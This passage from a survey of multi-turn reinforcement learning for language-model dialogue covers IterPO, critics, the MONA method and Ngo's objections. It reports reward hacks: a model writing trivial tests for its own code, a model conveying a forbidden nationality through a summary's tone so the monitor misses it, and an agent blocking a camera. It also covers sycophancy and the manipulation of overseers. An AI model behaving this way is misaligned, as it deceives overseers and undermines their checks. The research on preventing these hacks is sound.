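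The CollabLLM experiments also included real users, unlike those for MICA and MTPO. In the study, 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants, without knowing which. Satisfaction with CollabLLM was 17.6% higher than with the untrained model, and the work took 10.4% less time. Ratings for the untrained model fell between turns 6 and 9, while those for CollabLLM rose. One user complained that the untrained model agreed with nearly everything, and another that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The estimates are rough, with about 67 people per assistant, but they suggest that training with a reward from simulated turns can also help human users, at least in writing tasks.

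### A reward model that predicts the rest of the conversation

The sales system of Jiang and colleagues needs no user during training. It uses predicted Q-values as the reward in single-response training. Fitting the Q-function is ordinary supervised learning, in which the model takes the conversation history and a logged reply and learns to predict the discounted sum of the rewards that followed.

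The Q-function assumes that the *old* policy will write all later replies, but after training the *new* policy will write them. It is therefore not obvious that improving each reply by this standard improves the whole conversation. Jiang and colleagues apply a classical result, the *policy improvement theorem*. Write V^π(s) for the return expected from history s under policy π, and Q^π for the Q-values when π writes the later replies. If

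E[ Q^π(s, y) ] with y from π′ ≥ E[ Q^π(s, y) ] with y from π, for every history s,

then V^π′(s₁) ≥ V^π(s₁) for every opening s₁.

One way to see why is to replace the old policy one turn at a time. Let π′ write only the first reply and π the rest. By assumption, the expected return is at least as high as before. Now let π′ write the second reply as well. The assumption covers every history, including those that the new first reply leads to, so the return again can't fall. Continuing to the end of the conversation gives

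V^π′(s₁) − V^π(s₁) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · (average gain in Q^π at turn t)

where the average runs over the histories that π′ itself produces. No gain is negative, so the sum isn't either.

The job-application example shows how the pieces add up at γ = 1. The fitted rewards for the opening replies are 1.1 for A and 1.4 for B. Single-response training then prefers B, although A's own reward is higher. Suppose that training raises the probability of B from 50% to 80%. The average Q-value of the first reply rises from 1.25 to 1.34, a gain of 0.09. Suppose that training also raises the probability of a good second reply from 50% to 75%, which adds 0.05 to the second turn after either opening. The new policy's return is

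0.2 × (0.7 + 0.45) + 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.95) = 1.39

This exceeds the old return of 1.25 by 0.14, the sum of the two gains. If the developer had used the immediate rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 instead, the same algorithm would have favoured A. Choosing A 80% of the time, with the second replies unchanged, lowers the return to 1.16.

### Errors in the prediction

The theorem assumes exact Q-values. Jiang and colleagues extend it to a Q-function whose error is at most ε for any reply, and an optimiser that falls short of the best policy by at most δ on any history. Without a penalty for drifting from the old policy, as in their experiments, the result becomes

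V^π′(s₁) − V^π(s₁) ≥ −(δ + 2ε) / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is never positive, so this version limits how far the return can fall but doesn't guarantee an improvement. The limit is also loose. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the Q-values could lower the return by up to 0.2, even with a perfect optimiser.

The Q-function's estimates are likely to be wrong for replies that the logs don't contain. If the deployed policy nearly always writes the same kind of message, there is little data for estimating the value of any other kind. Jiang and colleagues suggest deploying a more varied policy, for example by prompting the model to vary its tone or length at random. The logged outcomes would then reflect the varied policy's later replies, and correcting for this would make the Q-function harder to fit.

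Estimates from logs can also be wrong about what caused an outcome. Zhang constructs two worlds that produce identical records of histories, actions and outcomes, although the action helps on average in one and harms in the other. This is possible because a factor missing from the text determines the action. The same problem might arise if human sales staff chose their messages after a phone call that the transcript leaves out. The policy's own messages avoid it if the Q-function is given the same history the policy had when it wrote them.

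### Six negotiations

The 2025 paper on Iterative PPO set out the method and its theory, and later versions add experiments. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, the version for ICLR 2026, calls the method Iterative GRPO and tests it in new conversational environments modelled on sales. The current revision calls it IterPO and uses six negotiation games, in which two copies of Qwen2.5-7B bargain over a price, a job offer or camping supplies.

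One copy is the policy, and the other stays fixed. In each of four rounds, the policy holds 400 conversations with the fixed copy. The researchers then fit a new Q-function to these conversations and train the policy with GRPO. The only reward is the value of the final deal, or 0 if there is no deal, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9 makes later deals worth less. The training step does not use the fixed copy.

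The most informative baseline is a version of IterPO with γ = 0 and everything else unchanged. A message then earns credit only if it ends the negotiation in a deal. The table gives the average discounted return on new scenarios:

| Game | Untrained | γ = 0 | KTO | ArCHer | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand goods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
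| Dividing items | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Project agreement | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

KTO is a form of shared credit because it treats every message as desirable if its conversation reached a deal and undesirable otherwise. IterPO had the highest return in five of the six games. The longer horizon clearly helped when the players divided items or negotiated a project, beating γ = 0 by 0.12 and 0.10. It made little difference for second-hand goods, and the two versions tied on camping supplies. A policy trained at γ = 0 can still learn to close deals, and closing quickly is most of what a policy needs to learn in a simple price negotiation with a bonus for speed.

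In the games about dividing items and negotiating a job offer, IterPO's policies learned to concede points that mattered little to them in return for points that mattered more. In the other four games, they mainly learned to reach an acceptable proposal sooner. Shorter conversations automatically raise the discounted return, but the undiscounted value of the deals also rose in all six games.

In the money game, ArCHer averaged 0.67 during training and 0.91 on the new scenarios. In the project game, it averaged 0.34 during training and 0.57 on the new scenarios. The other methods' scores differ much less between the two settings, so either set of ArCHer figures may be a misleading basis for comparison. The experiments also don't yet show how the methods would perform with real customers.

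### Critics with one value per turn

IterPO fits its Q-function to complete returns, which is *Monte Carlo* estimation. *Temporal-difference* learning instead trains the value of one turn to match the reward that follows plus the critic's prediction for the next turn. After reply A, the target would be 0.7 plus the predicted 0.4, regardless of what the second reply in that conversation earned. This reduces the noise, but errors in the predictions for late turns spread to earlier ones.

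ArCHer trained its utterance-level critic this way in 2024. Zhang reports that it learned effective multi-turn policies where PPO with a single reward per conversation failed. However, ArCHer has to train several networks at once, which Jiang and colleagues consider a source of instability. They chose complete returns partly to avoid this.

Later methods attach turn-level values to PPO. They usually combine the critic's predictions by *generalised advantage estimation*, which works backwards through the conversation:

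δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Here δₜ measures how much better turn t went than the critic expected, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the later surprises counts towards the advantage. Take the conversation that opens with A and continues with a good second reply, at γ = 1. The critic expects 1.25 at the start and 0.4 after A. The surprises are

δ₁ = 0.7 + 0.4 − 1.25 = −0.15

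δ₂ = 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1

With λ = 0, the first reply gets −0.15 and the second +0.1, which is the correct credit for each. With λ = 1, the first reply gets −0.05, because the second reply's lucky +0.1 is added to its credit. If the critic is wrong, a higher λ is safer because it relies more on observed rewards.

At λ = 0, the formula for the first reply contains no reward from any later turn, but it still covers the whole conversation because V(s₂) predicts the reward from the remaining turns.

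Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine values for turns with values for tokens. A critic with only turn-level values gives every token of a reply the same advantage, while one with only token-level values has to carry the outcome back through thousands of tokens. VETTA's critic has two outputs, one that predicts the return before a reply starts and one that predicts it before each token. The method subtracts the reply's average from its token advantages and adds the remainder to the turn advantage:

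A(token) = A(turn) + α · (token advantage − average token advantage in the reply)

Suppose a reply has a turn advantage of 0.1 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. With α = 1, subtracting the tokens' average of 0.3 from each and adding the turn advantage gives 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. These values average 0.1, so the token advantages change only how the reply's credit is distributed among its tokens.

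Chen and colleagues tested this on household tasks in a text world, a simulated shopping site, science tasks and Sokoban. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, VETTA succeeded in 95.5% of the household tasks, 76.0% of the shopping tasks and 52.2% of the science tasks. On all four benchmarks, its overall success rate was higher than every baseline's, including PPO with token values alone and PPO with turn values alone. The error bars come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

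The critic can also be much smaller than the policy. A critic with only the first two of the pretrained model's 28 layers gave better results than the full one on the household and shopping tasks and cut the critic's computing time by about 87% and 91%, respectively. None of the four benchmarks includes a user who replies, but if this result holds for dialogue, it weakens the usual objection to critics, which is the compute they need.

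Of the 42 papers read closely for the audit in Zhang's survey, 32 proposed methods that address the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps, more than for any of the other five problems in the audit. The survey ranks rerunning a conversation from a restored state as the strongest evidence for a credit estimate. A critic or a judge supplies only a prediction until someone compares it with such reruns.

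### A score can contain the future

Each update in several of these methods looks like ordinary per-response training. IterPO runs GRPO on single replies to fixed histories, and CollabLLM runs DPO on pairs of such replies. Per-turn scores and one-response updates do not by themselves shorten the horizon, because the score can account for later turns. IterPO's score covers the predicted rest of the conversation, and CollabLLM's covers w simulated turns.

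The horizon therefore depends on how the developer produced the score. IterPO and its γ = 0 baseline use the same code, kind of Q-function and training step, and differ only in the targets for the Q-function. In both, the training step uses a reward model that takes a history and a reply and outputs a number, as in standard RLHF, so finding the horizon requires knowing what the reward model learned to predict. With preference labels, the horizon depends on what the judge read. The judge may have read only the two replies, as in standard RLHF, or also how the conversation continued from each, as in some of the experiments of Shani and colleagues.

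IterPO's incentivized episode covers the whole conversation, with a delay of one deployment, even though nobody ever answers the replies that GRPO scores. Users did answer the logged replies, and their reactions determine which new replies the Q-function rates highly. If compliments led to more sales in one round, the next round would reinforce compliments. An overseer's forecast would not extend the episode in this way as long as observed outcomes never influence the overseer's judgments.

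## Training each turn on its own reward only

PPO and GRPO approximate the policy gradient. When the objective is the total reward over a conversation, the policy gradient weights the update to each reply by the rewards from that turn and all later turns. Training a reply on its own turn's reward only drops the later rewards, so the update ignores how the reply affects the rest of the conversation.

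### The term that carries credit back

Take a conversation of two turns. The policy π reads the history s₁ and writes y₁. The user answers, which produces the history s₂, and the policy writes y₂. The replies earn r₁ and r₂, and γ is 1. The probability of the whole conversation is

π(y₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, y₁) · π(y₂|s₂)

where P describes how the user responds. Training changes the network's parameters to raise the expected total, E[r₁ + r₂], and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which that total rises fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. P does not depend on the network's parameters, so its part drops out:

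∇E[r₁ + r₂] = E[ (∇log π(y₁|s₁) + ∇log π(y₂|s₂)) · (r₁ + r₂) ]

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The one that pairs the second reply with r₁ averages to zero, because r₁ is already settled when the policy writes y₂, and ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own replies. Three terms remain:

E[∇log π(y₁|s₁) · r₁] + E[∇log π(y₁|s₁) · r₂] + E[∇log π(y₂|s₂) · r₂]

The middle term multiplies the first reply's gradient by the second turn's reward. Myopic training deletes it and keeps the other two.

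In the job-application example, B earns 0.2 less than A on the first turn, but the turn that follows B earns 0.5 more than the turn that follows A. The pressure towards B is therefore −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3 with the middle term and −0.2 without it. While the two replies are equally likely, the network's raw score for B minus its raw score for A changes by a quarter of the pressure, so it rises by 0.075 with the term and falls by 0.05 without it. The second reply's own training is the same in both cases.

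The remaining term is the gradient of per-response training, with histories drawn from the policy's own conversations. It no longer points towards a higher total reward. A policy that settles on A averages 1.10 over the two turns, less than the 1.25 it started with, even though the training worked correctly.

### Approval in place of later rewards

Like a low γ, the deletion discourages useful questions along with flattery. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the deletion and supply foresight by another route. MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, and the team works at Google DeepMind. The policy chooses each step to maximise

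r_I(s, y) + r_A(s, y)

Here r_I is the step's immediate reward, and r_A is the approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model trained on human judgments, a hand-written rule or an AI model that applies written principles. It can take as long as it needs because the judging happens during training. The main restriction is that it must not see what the step led to.

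They target *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour that its developers would not want if they understood it. In a *multi-step* reward hack, the high return requires at least two steps. The flattering version of B is one, since the compliment lowers the first turn's reward by 0.2 and increases the total only when the user overrates the next letter.

Suppose that an overseer reads the first reply and forecasts how useful the next letter will be. The overseer expects a suitable letter after the clarifying question, and an ordinary one after either the generic letter or the compliment:

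| First reply | User's rating now | Approval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a generic letter | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| B, a clarifying question | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| B, a thin answer with a compliment | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Both versions of B totaled 1.4 when the two turns' ratings were added. Approval distinguishes between them based entirely on the overseer's judgment.

The code change is small. Farquhar and colleagues collect whole episodes, split each into single-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and run an ordinary policy gradient algorithm. Any critic also has to be trained on the split episodes, because a critic that predicts the full return would reintroduce r₂ into the first turn's update through its value estimate for the next history.

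### The theorem on control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about causal diagrams. These diagrams have a node for each action, state and reward, and an arrow wherever one directly influences another. An agent has a *control incentive* on a node if it could score higher by controlling that node directly. It has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through that node, to a reward in its objective.

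In ordinary reinforcement learning, the objective includes every later reward. Each action influences the states and rewards that follow, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. In MONA, the objective for an action includes only that action's immediate reward and approval. Later rewards are not part of this objective and do not influence it, so the agent has no control incentive on them.

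Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem also assumes that the diagram has no arrow from later states to the approval. If the overseer looks at outcomes before judging, that arrow exists, and the agent again has an incentive to control those states.

The theorem also does not describe what a trained model will do. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a myopic agent can carry out a multi-step hack by accident if the first step happens to look good on its own. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks. A model could also retain unwanted goals from earlier training.

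### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In the first of three experiments, a model turns a plain-language programming problem into tests and then writes code to pass them. This imitates a situation in which developers cannot check the work fully and rely on the model for part of the evaluation. One episode has two steps:

1. The model writes ten tests. A second language model scores them from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but its instructions do not mention how much of the problem the tests cover.
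2. The model writes the code. Its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for each character.

The test score counts a tenth as much as the code reward. The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt described it as a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

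The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned a reward hack after about 500 training steps. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA model sorted the list. Both methods used the same rewards, and both models tried the hack during training. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

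The credit in the formula explains the difference. Ordinary training credits the tests with the code reward that follows, which trivial tests make easy to get, while MONA credits them only with their own score. It is less clear why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests anyway, since ten copies of one correct test should score as well as ten varied ones.

Filan (2025) raised this in an interview with David Lindner, one of the lead researchers. Lindner thinks the model doesn't write trivial tests by default and that MONA creates no pressure to start. He also thinks the scoring model probably gives higher scores to more comprehensive tests, despite its instructions. The team never tried a scorer that checks only correctness. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cutting the credit removed a pressure towards trivial tests, but weaker evidence that MONA pushes against them.

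### Smuggling a forbidden fact past a monitor

In the second experiment, the model summarises a loan application for a later decision-maker. Then, seeing only its own summary, it accepts or rejects the loan. It must not use the applicant's nationality, and a monitoring model penalises any mention of it in the summary.

The researchers built the data so that a model earns more reward if it cheats by using the applicant's nationality. Nationality, English or Welsh, matches the "correct" decision every time, while cash flow matches it in 70% of cases. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

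The model given ordinary training scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The model's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality, which the summaries never mentioned but conveyed through their tone. For an applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary of the Welsh version described the debt burden as very low, while the summary of the English version stressed how little money was left. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

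MONA hardly guided the first step here. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results stayed much the same. Lindner told Filan that the applications contain only five to ten relevant facts and that the summary has no length limit, so a model can easily repeat everything useful without an incentive. A harder first step would have been a stronger test of the approval.

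### Blocking the camera

The two language-model tasks have only two steps. For longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used *Camera Dropbox*, a 4×4 grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole in one corner. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box fall in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it delivers and −0.01 for each move. The researchers want the agent to deliver one box, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can deliver both.

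Approval in this environment equalled the return that a policy already behaving as intended would go on to earn, plus random noise to imitate a fallible overseer. The researchers could set the agent's horizon exactly, from one step to the whole episode. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent delivered one box. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often. Noisier approval made a one-step agent more likely to fail at the task, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

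Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

Two further tests used PPO and a neural network. In the first, over ten runs, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera and MONA learned to deliver one box. MONA also changes which strategies an agent tries, so the agent might have avoided the hack only because it rarely tried it. That explanation can't apply to the second test, in which the researchers started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack in roughly the time it had taken to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

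A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this and earned more when they did, but they ended up bidding to their limits under both ordinary training and MONA. Ordinary training evidently doesn't find every multi-step hack that would earn more reward, so MONA has nothing to prevent in some settings.

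### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a less pure form of approval in the loan task. They replaced the overseer's forecast with a simulation in which a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The update was still myopic because the model being trained received no credit for its own later step. The model nevertheless learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because the tone influenced the frozen copy's decision.

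The frozen model had never learned a code. A separate test suggests that ordinary training also starts by exploiting habits the original model already had. Early on, a frozen decision-maker did nearly as well with the ordinary model's summaries as the ordinary model did itself. The gap widened later, as the ordinary model learned to read its own hints better than the frozen one could.

Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

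| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Rewards only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | The overseer must be able to see why the step helps |
| The overseer delegates the prediction, for example to a prediction market | The predictors may expect a high score without reporting that a hack causes it |
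| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the real task, and the final reward determines the approval | Same as ordinary training |

Their language-model experiments used the second method. CollabLLM's simulated turns and the Q-functions of the sales system belong near the bottom of the table.

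### A learned overseer

The camera experiments relied on an overseer that knew the right behaviour exactly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a preprint, replaced it with one that learns from examples. One classifier predicts the probability that a move belongs to intended behaviour, another predicts the probability that it belongs to a hack, and the difference between them is the reward. The table gives the percentage of episodes with each behaviour:

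| | Ordinary PPO | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7 | 99.9 | 11.9 |

Heath took the first two columns from data the MONA team had released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. Only the last column is new, and it comes from a very short run. The pilot used between 768 and 3,072 PPO steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. The best run had 1,536 steps, which is about 30 full episodes of 50 moves if each step is one move.

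Its average true return was −0.363. An agent that wanders for 50 moves without delivering a box gets −0.5, so this agent probably did that in most episodes. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack, so the zero in the last column is little evidence that learned approval is safe. The 11.9% is also only weak evidence that learned approval can't work.

### What the MONA team doesn't claim

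MONA has no effect on hacks that fit within one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of *sycophancy*, in which an assistant tells users what they want to hear. If a reply agrees with a user's mistaken belief and the user rates that reply highly, the reward arrives on the same turn. In the coding task, the model could similarly write code that listed the expected output for each test. A penalty on length, separate from MONA, discouraged this. The researchers argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect, and recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge individual steps.

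They also expect it to reduce performance in some settings. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in the second game it played a move that baffled expert commentators and later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance. MONA would make such moves difficult or impossible to learn, along with harmful strategies that are equally hard to understand.

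For these reasons, the team did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still notice and correct. They advised more monitoring first, but warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training, since the loan experiment showed that a model can learn to satisfy the monitor while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

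### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against myopic training in 2020. His first objection was that it makes supervision harder. In ordinary training, a supervisor can wait until an email gets a response before rewarding the agent, and the algorithm assigns credit to the email. A myopic supervisor has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Supervising a capable agent this way requires predicting the effects of everything it does, which may take more skill than the agent itself has.

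He also argued that the safety benefit is partly an illusion. For any approval function M, there is an ordinary reward that leads to the same best behaviour:

R(s, y, s′) = M(s, y) − γ · max M(s′, y′)

where s′ is the next history and the maximum runs over the replies y′ to it. In the job-application example, suppose for simplicity that the second turn always earns its average. Approval of 1.1 for A and 1.4 for B on the first turn, with 0.4 and 0.9 on the second, gives first-turn rewards of 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 and 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 at γ = 1. These are the original ratings. Training myopically on that approval and training with full credit on those ratings therefore favour the same reply.

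The equation is correct, but it shows only that some approval functions are as dangerous as some rewards, not that the approval people actually give is as dangerous as the rewards they write. Supporters of myopic training believe that small errors in approval do much less damage than small errors in reward, because each step has to look good to the overseer separately. This is an empirical claim, and the MONA experiments support it only in settings where the hack looks odd to an overseer who reads one step.

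The most serious part of Ngo's case concerns manipulation, and Filan raised it with Lindner. In Ngo's view, any forecast detailed enough to train a capable agent is also detailed enough to mislead the forecaster. For example, an AI might write a novel one paragraph at a time and receive approval for each. The supervisor judges the first paragraph by imagining the rest of the book. If the rest contains propaganda for AI, the supervisor might be swayed by the imagined text, or might not recognise it as propaganda and expect the book to sell. The supervisor would then approve the first step of a manipulative plan.

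MONA's rule that approval must not use observed outcomes partly addresses this. The loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker shows that the rule is necessary, since breaking it brought the hack back. But the rule isn't sufficient. If the overseer in the job-application table forecast the user's next rating instead of the next letter's usefulness, both versions of B would get 0.9 in approval and 1.4 in total. Training would then reinforce the compliment even though the overseer had observed no outcomes. The judge prompt described earlier calls for this kind of forecast, since the judge must pick the answer that readers are more likely to upvote.

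Lindner conceded that outcome reward can affect approval when the overseer predicts the outcome, and that he has no general way to prevent this. Filan described the dangerous case as a middle level of knowledge, where the overseer foresees the high score but not its cause. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score won't reward the hack, and neither will one who foresees it and understands the cause. Lindner expects the dangerous case to be rare, because someone who can predict an outcome well usually knows how it comes about. That seems plausible for a person thinking through a plan, but less so for a reward model trained on past ratings, which can learn that compliments precede high scores without representing the reason.

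The timing of the scoring also matters. If a developer waits until a conversation ends and has a judge read the whole transcript and score each reply separately, each update uses only that reply's score, but the score depends on what followed. Ngo called this arrangement semi-myopic and noted that it takes less work for the supervisor and is more open to manipulation. The judge in the search experiments of Wei and colleagues reads the whole transcript in this way, so setting their γ to 0 would not make the training myopic in MONA's sense.

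On the possible loss of performance, Lindner argues that people can often recognise good work they couldn't produce. He says he regularly approves of students' research proposals that he would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future return an expert would earn after each step, a perfectly trained MONA policy earns at least as much as the expert. How much more it can earn is unknown. To find out, Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgment. Lindner thought this would be a good experiment for others to run.

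Ngo also argued that a myopically trained model might still look ahead, because earning approval for far-sighted plans requires planning. Carlsmith similarly thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, whether the episodes are long or are short ones "aimed at inducing long-term optimization". Later rewards can also affect earlier behaviour in ways that the gradient formula leaves out, which the next section describes.

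### What carries over to dialogue

None of these experiments is an open-ended conversation with a user. The same algebra applies to such conversations because it does not depend on who writes the text between the policy's replies. Lindner described ordinary RLHF on single responses as "kind of MONA already". For dialogue, MONA adds the explicit forecast, with the option of live conversations.

The frozen loan officer is the closest thing to a user in the experiments. It is separate from the policy, reads the policy's message and then does something that affects the score. The policy learned to influence it through tone alone. A user simulator could play the same role. If approval came from simulated later turns, a policy could learn whatever phrasing sways the simulator, without needing to coordinate with its own later replies.

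Another problem arises when users rate every reply, because the conversation influences the same people who judge it. If a compliment in one reply makes a user rate the next reply more generously, myopic training doesn't credit the compliment. The increase counts toward the next reply's reward, where a good baseline subtracts it. But a compliment that raises the rating of its own reply gets full credit, as it would under any of the methods described so far.

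Some evidence suggests that approval-like scores can train a useful conversational model. In MICA, training on the judge's immediate scores alone kept most of the gain over the untrained models, though only in emotional support.

Training on dialogue also requires deciding how long a step should be. Farquhar and colleagues suggest the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and Lindner adds that a model should not be able to do irreversible harm within it. One chat reply usually meets both conditions. A day-long turn with many tool calls may not, and Lindner suggests assessing the agent's approach after an hour instead. His team first tried more complex environments, but the language models of the time rarely found reasonable strategies that training could reinforce. By mid-2025 he expected such experiments to be much easier.

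## How later turns can still shape the model

A developer who scores each turn separately usually wants a horizon of one turn. The score itself can lengthen that horizon if it predicts later turns, as IterPO's does, or depends on their outcome. Even when each score concerns only its own turn, later turns can affect the model through the calculation of the advantage, the way an algorithm averages its data, or the choice of which trained model to keep. If a developer prevents all of these effects, the model may still plan ahead, because rewards are not the only source of its behaviour.

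### The critic's prediction at the turn boundary

PPO code for multi-turn training typically treats each token as a separate step, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, point out. It applies generalised advantage estimation backwards over the whole conversation and has to skip the user's messages between the replies. The code of VeRL carries two numbers over each gap, the critic's value at the start of the next reply and the advantage of that reply's first token. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes the same technique. For the last token of the first reply, the calculation is

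δ = r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(last token)

A = δ + γλ · A(first token of the second reply)

Both V(s₂) and the final term concern the second turn. If the only reward comes at the end of the conversation, that reward should reach the earlier replies through these terms. If the developer wants each reply to learn only from its own score, these terms leak credit from later turns into earlier replies.

Removing one of the two terms is not enough. In the job-application example, reply A earns 0.7 and leads to 0.4 on the next turn, while reply B earns 0.5 and leads to 0.9. Take γ = 1, an accurate critic and, for now, replies that count as single steps. The average advantages are:

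| What the developer removes | Reply A | Reply B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.15 | +0.15 | B |
| the second reply's advantage | −0.15 | +0.15 | B |
| also V(s₂), but the critic still predicts the whole conversation | −0.55 | −0.75 | A |
| also the later rewards in the critic's training targets | +0.10 | −0.10 | A |

The mistake in the second row is easy to make because the code looks myopic once the developer has cut the chain of advantages at the turn boundary. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately make this cut in one part of their method, and note that the last token of each turn still takes in the value of the next turn.

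The third row looks safe, since A is still ahead by 0.2, but it stops being safe when a reply has many tokens. Suppose that the first token settles whether the reply will be A or B, and that nothing afterwards changes the critic's prediction. A critic trained on whole conversations predicts 1.1 once the reply is clearly A and 1.4 once it is clearly B. The first token's advantage is then higher for B than for A by

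0.3 − 0.5λᵏ

where k is the number of tokens between the first and the last. At λ = 1 this is −0.2, the correct myopic answer. At λ = 0.95, the value in NVIDIA's example settings, it turns positive at k = 10. In any reply longer than ten tokens, the critic's expectations about the next turn would outweigh the reply's own score.

The critic therefore has to learn from single-turn rewards too, as in MONA. In VeRL the critic's targets are the advantages plus the old values, so ending the advantage calculation at each turn boundary corrects both the advantages and the targets. Code that computes the targets separately needs a correction in each calculation.

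Setting γ to 0 in token-level code does not work, because the same γ applies between the tokens of a reply. The score arrives at the last token, so earlier tokens would get no credit. Li and colleagues avoid this by treating each reply as one action, so γ applies only between turns. *VAGEN* (2025), a method for agents that work with images as well as text, uses separate discount factors for turns and tokens. With the turn-level factor at 0, its turn-level advantage is the turn's reward minus the critic's prediction.

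Ren and colleagues measured where a critic's predictions change in 2,048 attempts by a search agent, totaling 16,323 turns. In the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variance in the critic's values. The value passed from one turn to the next therefore probably contains most of what the critic has learned about the outcome. All the attempts came from one training run with a single final reward, so the share could be quite different in dialogue.

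### A mean that includes later rewards

Methods without a critic can leak too. Suppose that a developer holds eight conversations of two turns each, gives every reply its own score, and subtracts the mean of all sixteen scores. The first reply of a conversation gets

A = r₁ − (r₁ + r₂ + the other fourteen scores) / 16

= (15/16) · r₁ − (1/16) · r₂ − (1/16) · (the other fourteen scores)

The other fourteen scores come from conversations that this reply can't influence, so on average they have no effect on its update. The second score in the same conversation does depend on the first reply, so the update contains E[∇log π(y₁|s₁) · r₂], the term that myopic training is meant to remove, with a weight of −1/16.

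The minus sign means that training slightly discourages first replies that make the second turn go well. In the example, B scores 0.2 lower on the first turn and raises the second-turn score by 0.5. The pressure towards B is −0.2 × 15/16 = −0.188 without the leak and −0.219 with it. The leak therefore discourages B slightly more, which is desirable if B is the compliment but not if it is the clarifying question.

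With N conversations of T turns, each later reward has a weight of −1/(NT). The weights on all turns after the first reply sum to −(T − 1)/(NT), which approaches −1/N in long conversations. For four conversations of 30 turns, the sum is about −0.24. MICA's group-level advantage pools the scores of four conversations in this way, so even its setting with only immediate rewards was not strictly myopic. In a batch of a thousand conversations, the sum is negligible.

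Dividing by the standard deviation can also let a later reward affect earlier turns, because that reward changes the spread. VeRL normalises over all the response tokens it receives, so a long later reply counts for more in the mean than a short one. A developer can avoid these effects by normalising each turn position separately, so that first replies are compared only with other first replies.

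### Altering a recorded reward

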